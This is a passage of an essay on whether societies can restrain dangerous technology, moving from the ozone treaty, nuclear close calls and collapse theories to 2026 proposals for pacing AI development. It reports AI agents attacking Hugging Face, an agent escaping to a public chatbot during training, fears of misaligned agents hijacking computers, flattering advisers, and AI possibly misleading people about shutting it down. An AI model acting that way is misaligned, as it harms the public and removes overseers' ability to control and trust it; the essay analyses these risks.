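Part of the lake has since come back. Kazakhstan completed a dam in 2005 that holds river water in the small northern basin. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s North Aral Recovery Anchors Broader Environmental Push* (2026) puts the basin's volume at about 23.5 billion cubic metres in July, up from 18.9 billion at the end of 2022. The official figures differ slightly, since Euronews (2026) reported 24.1 billion in February. The whole lake held 1,090 billion in 1960. The southern part remains severely depleted, and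 water kept behind the dam cannot reach it.

### The ozone layer

Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 to replace refrigerator gases that could poison people when they leaked. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals.

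Governments reached the agreement before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the hole. They therefore restrained themselves because of a forecast, which is one of the things moral wisdom requires. It also helped that a handful of companies made most of the CFCs, and that the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. Countries that stayed out faced trade restrictions, and richer members later paid poorer ones to change their factories. Governments then tightened the limits as evidence accumulated, until they had phased out nearly all production of the chemicals the treaty controls.

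The effect is measurable. The World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency, reports in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that ozone-destroying substances over Antarctica have declined by about a third since their peak around 2000, measured against the level before the hole appeared. If policies stay in place, the agency expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over Antarctica and by 2040 over most of the world.

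The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to this trend. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades. TASS's *Ozone hole shrinks to its smallest in decades in 2025* reports that at most 36.7 million tonnes of ozone were missing that year, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, because unusually strong winds around the pole kept the cold air together for longer. It reached 10.5 million square miles, and The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) estimates that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had been as high as in 2000.

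So a society can discover that a useful technology endangers everyone, and stop in time. This refutes premise 3 if it is read as a law without exceptions, but not if it is read as a claim about risk. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, thought luck had played a large part. Bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. In his Nobel lecture, Crutzen said that if industry had based its refrigerants on bromine instead, there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere in the 1970s, before anybody knew what to look for.

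CFCs were also easier to give up than AI would be. People wanted cold food and didn't care which gas produced it, and no army expected better refrigeration to give it an advantage in war.

### Nuclear close calls

After the 1946 proposals for international control of atomic energy failed, rival states built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, but no state has used one in war since Nagasaki. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but in 2026 only nine do.

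Several times, though, people came close to using the weapons by mistake. On 9 November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because somebody had fed data from a training exercise into the live system. Officers checked with radar stations and satellites, which showed no missiles. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he did not yet know this. He doubted that the United States would begin a war with only five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. The satellite system had apparently mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches.

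People who believe the warning attribute the outcome of these events to luck, such as Arkhipov's presence on the submarine B-59 in 1962. Their opponents reply that the safeguards worked. Both descriptions fit the American alarm of 1979, when one part of the system failed and another caught the error. Petrov's case supports the believers better because, although his judgement was excellent, the system depended on who was working that night.

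The long record of nuclear non-use cannot settle the matter by itself. If the risk of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for the 81 years since 1945 would be about 44 per cent, but the same yearly risk would give about a 63 per cent chance of nuclear war over the next century. The record does count against much higher estimates, since at 5 per cent a year the chance of 81 years without nuclear war would have been less than 2 per cent.

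### Two theories of collapse

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the American archaeologist Joseph Tainter explained collapse as the result of diminishing returns on complexity. A society solves its problems by becoming more complex, adding officials, soldiers, canals and specialists that take resources to maintain. The first additions bring large benefits, but later ones require more resources and achieve less. Eventually the society uses so much to maintain itself that it has too little left to withstand a bad harvest or an invasion, and people may be better off abandoning the whole system.

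Rome is Tainter's main example. At first, plunder paid for its conquests. When the plunder ran out, emperors still had to pay for armies and administrators, so they put less silver in the coins and raised taxes until some peasants left their land. Each measure was a reasonable answer to an urgent problem. Moral wisdom has almost no part in this explanation, because wise emperors would have faced the same costs. Tainter dismissed as mystical the idea that civilisations die from decadence.

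Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, gives a more political explanation in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He calls large states and empires Goliaths because they rest on some people dominating others. Goliaths grew where rulers could seize stored grain, control the best weapons and stop people from leaving. Elites then took more and more for themselves, fought over it and weakened everybody else. Eventually, a drought or an enemy that the society might once have survived brought it down. Kemp notes that many ordinary people lived better afterwards. Skeletons suggest that people grew taller after the western Roman empire fell.

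Kemp does give character a role, since he thinks hierarchies favour leaders who are unusually narcissistic, ruthless and manipulative, while most people are fairly cooperative. But his remedies include citizens' assemblies and limits on wealth, which aim more to change who decides than to improve everyone's character. This fits the Aral Sea, where the people who lost their fish had not chosen to grow the cotton. It fits the Musket Wars less well, since each tribe had to arm itself whatever its leader was like.

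Both theories are easier to apply after a collapse than before one. Nearly every ancient state was unequal, including those that lasted for centuries, and a historian who already knows that a society fell can usually find some burden it could not sustain. To predict a collapse, Tainter would need a way to measure returns on complexity in advance, and Kemp would need to show how much inequality is too much. New technology is not the usual cause of collapse in either theory, but Tainter and Kemp both fear that a modern collapse would be worldwide, and Kemp includes nuclear weapons and AI among the dangers.

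### AI and the Late Bronze Age

Around 1200 BC, several states around the eastern Mediterranean fell within a few decades. The Hittite empire broke up, raiders burned the trading city of Ugarit, and the Greeks lost their palaces and then went without writing for some four centuries. Egyptian inscriptions describe attacks by groups that historians call the Sea Peoples. In an Arab News column, Rafael Hernandez de Santiago compares the Sea Peoples with the forces that AI lets loose, such as hackers, powerful companies and AI agents. He concludes that civilisation becomes vulnerable when its systems "become more complex than its capacity to govern them".

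The Bronze Age collapse is evidence about AI, and not only an illustration, if AI shares the feature that caused it. Historians disagree about the cause. Their candidates include drought, earthquakes, famine, rebellion, invasion and the failure of trade, probably in combination. None of these is a new technology that rulers could not control. The column bases its comparison on speed, arguing that the raiders moved faster than institutions could respond. But the kingdoms had ships too, and the raiders' speed advantage over them was far smaller than the advantage an AI agent acting in milliseconds has over a legislature.

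A better match for the warning comes from the historian Robert Drews, who argued in *The End of the Bronze Age* (1993) that raiders with new swords and javelins had learned to defeat the chariots on which kingdoms depended. If he was right, a change in weapons did overturn the existing order, although most historians give weapons a smaller role. Even then, the new weapons belonged to the attackers, not to the kingdoms that fell.

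The column's point about dependence is stronger. Bronze needs tin, which came from far away, much as advanced AI needs chips that very few factories can make. But the tin trade had continued for centuries before the collapse. Egypt also depended on imports and survived, though weaker, and the Phoenician ports later flourished. Anyone who argues that dependence causes collapse has to explain these cases. The column also uses the Sea Peoples to stand for at least four different things, and an image that flexible would fit almost any future. The column's advice to build in spare capacity and keep humans in charge of critical systems is sensible, but it doesn't depend on the comparison with the Sea Peoples.

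### The cases nobody can record

Historians can study collapses on the scale of the Bronze Age collapse because they leave ruins, neighbours and descendants. A catastrophe that killed everybody would leave nobody to study it, so people can only look back on a past without one, however dangerous that past was.

Suppose that a thousand planets each invent the same kind of technology. On 500 of them it is harmless. On the other 500 it has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within a century. A hundred years later, people survive on all 500 safe planets and about 450 of the dangerous ones. Historians on all 950 report that nothing terrible happened. If a historian thinks she is equally likely to live on any of these planets, the chance that hers is a safe one is 500 ÷ 950, or about 53 per cent. It was 50 per cent before the technology arrived, so a century of survival is only weak evidence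 that the technology is safe.

Some philosophers argue that she should not add even the extra three points, because she could not have observed anything except survival and so learns nothing from observing it. Others think she is right to count it, since more historians survive on safe planets. The disagreement would matter more if the danger were much greater. With a 90 per cent chance of death on the dangerous planets, only 50 of those would have historians left, and by her reasoning she could be 91 per cent confident that her own planet was safe.

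A clean record is not evidence of danger on either view. A writer who says humanity has survived only by luck needs other evidence of the danger, because humanity would also have survived in a safe world.

Close calls are better evidence, since people live to report them. A world often on the edge of catastrophe should have many more near misses than one that was not. But governments and companies have reasons to hide them, and some become public only years later. The public did not hear about Petrov until the 1990s, and most of the world did not learn what Arkhipov had done until 2002. Companies hold most of the records on AI. The public first heard about the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face, not from OpenAI.

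## Attempts to slow technology or raise wisdom, and their results

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a rule for how careful a society should be when it cannot tell how close it is to disaster. If some forecasters expect a technology to bring great benefits and others think it could end human life or ruin what makes it human, he argued, people have a duty to give the worse forecast priority.

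Jonas argued that human power now far exceeded anyone's ability to predict its effects. Evolution works through small changes, and the harmful ones tend to die out, but technology makes large changes, some of them irreversible. He accepted that a person may gamble with his own life, but denied that anyone may gamble with the existence of humanity. As an exception, he allowed a leader to stake everything to save people from a terrible evil, but never to improve a life that is already tolerable. By this standard, a company could not justify a small risk of extinction by promising to cure diseases, though it might try to justify one by claiming that a tyrant would otherwise build the same technology first.

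The usual objection is that restraint can also lead to deaths. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strict rule of precaution forbids every option, since doing nothing has dangers too. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close its nuclear power stations early. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the country burned more fossil fuel as a result, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Dario Amodei of Anthropic writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease only a few years before doctors could cure it.

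A rough calculation shows how much a pause in developing advanced AI would have to reduce risk to save lives overall. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent 1 per cent of these deaths, a pause that postponed this benefit by a year would lead to 600,000 more deaths. It would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people by more than about 1 in 13,000. That is a tiny reduction compared with Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 risk from unaligned AI. But if the pause did not reduce the risk at all, those 600,000 lives would be lost without any being saved.

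Jonas's rule also does not help when both forecasts are terrible. One person may fear that AI will destroy humanity, while another fears that humanity will not survive an engineered plague without AI's help. To decide between these forecasts, they would have to compare probabilities, which Jonas hoped to avoid.

### Six requests for restraint

People had been asking scientists and governments to hold back long before Jonas wrote, with mixed results.

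| Year | What the proposal asked for | Who agreed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | The Bishop of Ripon: close physics and chemistry laboratories for ten years | No laboratory | A debate in the newspapers |
| 1946 | The Baruch Plan: give an international authority control of dangerous atomic work | Ten of the twelve countries on a UN commission, but not the Soviet Union | An arms race |
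| 1974–75 | Berg's letter and the Asilomar conference: postpone some genetic experiments, then do them under safety rules | Nearly all the biologists concerned | Official guidelines |
| 2000 | Bill Joy: give up the most dangerous research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics | No government | More public money for nanotechnology |
| 2023 | An open letter: stop training AI more powerful than GPT-4 for six months | No leading AI company | More powerful models |
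| 2025 | A public statement: prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | No government | Continued development |

In a 1927 sermon to visiting scientists in Leeds, the Bishop of Ripon, Edward Burroughs, suggested a halt to science, "at the risk of being lynched by some of my hearers". He wanted the energy that went into laboratories to go into learning how to live together. If chemists had obeyed him, they would not have made Prontosil, the first sulphonamide drug against bacterial infections, in 1932. Physicists would not have discovered the neutron that year, which would have postponed the atomic bomb. A general halt blocks both helpful and dangerous discoveries, and nobody in 1927 could have known which ones to allow.

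American officials and scientists were far more specific in the Acheson–Lilienthal report of early 1946. They doubted that inspectors could police national atomic industries, because a factory making fuel for power stations looks much like one making material for bombs. They proposed that an international authority should own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. Any other uranium mining would then be a violation, so inspectors would not have to determine its purpose.

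The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first. Stalin's bomb project was well under way, so even a more generous American offer might have failed.

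In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other American scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with rules that required stricter precautions for experiments judged more dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health turned these rules into guidelines the next year, and a laboratory that broke them could lose its federal grants. Officials relaxed the rules as the experiments proved safer than feared. By 1978 scientists had used bacteria to produce human insulin, so the delay seems to have done little harm.

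Asilomar succeeded in that people followed its recommendations, but this does not show that restraint prevented a disaster, since the danger turned out to be small. It also did not restrain the Soviet Union, which was starting a secret programme to make germs more dangerous with the new methods. The international treaty against biological weapons had no inspectors to look for such a programme.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, most feared technologies that could copy themselves, such as engineered germs and tiny robots. In a Wired article, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, he proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. But the same knowledge could produce medicines, and he did not specify where researchers should stop. In 2003 Congress authorised $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research over four years.

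The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter gave AI companies a clear limit and a date. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company, xAI, a few months later. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he asks what anyone would have done with the extra months, since the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair criticism of a pause for laboratory research, but governments could have used the time to train inspectors and negotiate, neither of which required a more capable model.

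The same institute released the 2025 statement, whose signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. They wanted to ban superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported building it. Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) that more than 70 British MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham in September to back the MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban. The government replied that this was not the right approach.

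### How Amodei changed his position

In January 2026, Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He thought the method for building powerful AI was so simple that somebody would always use it, and he expected at most a "slight moderation" from denying chips to authoritarian states. But he said much stronger action might be justified if better evidence of imminent danger appeared.

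By June, Anthropic was planning to ask governments, researchers and rival companies whether a coordinated slowdown could work, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The company worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, thought the big companies were jumping on a "hype train".

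In July, AI company employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The letter asked for government help with joint international work on technical and political ways to control the pace of automated AI development, as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. AI Futures Project uses "pacing" to mean controlling when companies in a jurisdiction may develop AI above a specified level of ability. The employees were thus asking for a way to slow development, without specifying when to use it. The same month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI later paused some of its training.

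Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a more capable group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

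Amodei proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei believed that using an extra year or two to improve alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

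This was a real change, though smaller than a comparison with "fundamentally untenable" suggests. In January he had said that new evidence would change his mind, and by September he thought he had it. But he still opposed a halt and had no proven way to make authoritarian states comply.

*Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in the Indian Express, quotes OpenAI head Sam Altman as agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier". Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the co-founder's proposal, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Governments were less enthusiastic. Alberto reports that Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", while the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, saw the proposal as an attempt to hold China back and preserve American dominance.

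Later that month OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, say the pause has "a real competitive cost" and complain that they had to decide without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, links the pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task.

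On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026) calls voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord has four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the company's board. None of them requires a company to slow down. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method.

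### Three proposals on one day

On 30 November Amodei, OpenAI and the British prime minister each made a new proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei again called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but asked for a law requiring risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the law would also let regulators block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to build the next one, except for work on safety.

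Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of 14 days and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the delay let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. This at least partly answers Amodei's own question about what to do with extra time. But he called the company's measures experiments, so it has not promised to keep them.

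The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he assumes for the sake of argument that the dangerous stretch of self-improvement would take six more generations of models. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six of the waits Amodei wants in law would total 360 to 540 days, close to the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in September. Even these totals overstate the delay, because older models could keep helping with the research during each wait.

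Others doubt that outsiders could tell whether Anthropic had waited at all. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, argues that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or can see the new one, and that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work. Its author does believe there was some delay, because the company had already disclosed one in the prospectus for its November stock market listing, where a false statement could have legal consequences.

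OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, which society could relax as safety methods improved. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold of ability. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better.

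A shared measure would be useful, but this one has problems. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was at a tipping point. According to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), he wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists the compact's aims as human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment, and public benefit. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer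 AI*, warns that the effort needs both the United States and China. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it would be about eight times as great by the time the leaders met.

### What is binding

Most of what companies and governments announced in 2026 has no legal force.

| Measure | Does it slow AI? | Is it legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU and Californian laws on frontier AI | Not directly | Yes |
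| American export controls on AI chips | Yes, in China | Yes |
| White House accord | No | No |
| OpenAI's September pause | Yes, for a time | No |
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | Slightly | No |
| Amodei's proposed law | It would | No legislature has passed it |
| Manchester compact | Not directly | Nobody has signed it |

The chip controls are the only binding measure in the table meant to slow AI development, and they apply to a rival of the United States, which has tightened them further. Diario TI reports that new rules on remote access to chips led Nvidia to suspend shipments to South-East Asia.

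California's law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy that law and kept a separate one. A company can therefore comply with the law while using a different framework to make its actual decisions.

### What the successful attempts had in common

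Asilomar and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer changed what people did. So did the 1963 treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In all three cases, few people or organisations had to agree at first, and the activity was fairly easy to check. Instruments on another continent could detect a nuclear explosion in the air, and biologists' work was visible because they needed grants and wanted to publish their results.

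The requests were also limited. The test ban left out underground explosions, which were hard to tell from earthquakes, and Asilomar let most research continue. Refrigerator makers could switch to another gas. By contrast, the Bishop of Ripon asked every physicist and chemist to stop work, and Baruch asked the Soviet Union not to build a weapon that its main rival already had.

These are only a few cases, chosen with knowledge of how they ended. The Baruch Plan also shows that a proposal involving only a few countries can still fail if they distrust each other. Still, the list is a reasonable guide to which proposals might succeed.

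AI meets the first condition for now. Diario TI reports that the leading American companies' models are usually a few months apart from one another and sometimes six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Training a frontier model also takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which very few factories can make. Proposals for a treaty on superintelligence usually start with these chips, since governments could track them and limit how much computing goes into a single model. But as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with fewer chips, more groups will be able to build such models, and a treaty would have to cover all of those groups.

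Checking is harder because an inspector can find a data centre by its electricity use but can't easily tell whether its chips are running a hospital's software or a dangerous training run. Evaluators embedded in AI companies could look more closely. METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models, reported in November that the company's progress had nearly doubled in speed over the past year, mostly because of its own AI. According to Diario TI, Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons. thezvi writes that evaluators have not received the full access companies promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

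A limited request for AI, such as a wait of 60 to 90 days, is easy to write, but a request small enough for companies to accept may do too little, as Häggström complains about the 14 days. AI also has no equivalent of the new refrigerator gas. The most promising requests therefore bind every leading company equally and let outsiders check the result, so that a rival can't gain an advantage by ignoring them. Amodei's proposed waiting period could do this within the United States if Congress passed it and evaluators had full access, but it would not bind China.

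### Using AI to become wiser

The alternative to slowing the technology is to raise the wisdom of the people who use it. Persson and Savulescu suggested doing this with drugs or genetic changes, but a more practical proposal is to use AI itself. Amodei hoped in January that people could use AI they trusted to anticipate and prevent problems caused by rapid progress. The best argument for this is that if wisdom has to keep up with AI, it may need a source that improves just as fast. Schools and customs take generations to improve judgement, while a better AI adviser could reach hundreds of millions of people within months.

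Some experiments with AI have had encouraging results. Google DeepMind researchers built a system to help small groups in Britain find common ground on divisive political questions. It read each member's opinion, drafted a statement for the whole group and revised it after criticism. In a study published in Science in 2024, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups became less divided. The same year, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues found that people who could consult an AI assistant made forecasts about a quarter more accurate. An assistant designed to be overconfident also helped, which suggests that part of the benefit came from talking the question through.

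Myra Cheng and colleagues, however, reported in 2025 that leading AI models approved of users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. Participants who discussed a personal quarrel with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated the flattering model more highly, so a company that trains its models to please customers may produce worse advisers.

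The main objection to seeking wiser advice from advanced AI is that people want this advice because they are not sure they can trust advanced AI. Amodei's hope applied only to AI that was not trying to kill people, did not serve an oppressive government and was really working on people's behalf, so it assumes that the hardest problems have already been solved.

One reply is to start with advice that people can check. A forecast of next month's inflation turns out right or wrong, and an AI assistant with a good record on a thousand such questions has earned some trust. But it could still mislead people about whether to shut it down, and its record would not reveal this. On moral questions, often no later event shows who was right. The sensible use of AI is therefore to look for evidence and objections that people then examine for themselves, while someone else makes decisions about the AI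 itself.

Even perfect advice would supply only part of what is missing, because moral wisdom includes holding back, and companies that already understand the danger still fall into Amodei's trap. AI might help more by making agreements easier to check. An AI inspector could read all of a company's secret records, report only whether the company had broken a rule, and then be deleted, so rivals would learn nothing else. This would remove much of the reason for keeping METR's evaluators away from the evidence. But the companies and governments relying on the inspector would first need to know that nobody had tampered with it and that it was not deceiving them, and researchers cannot yet reliably establish either.
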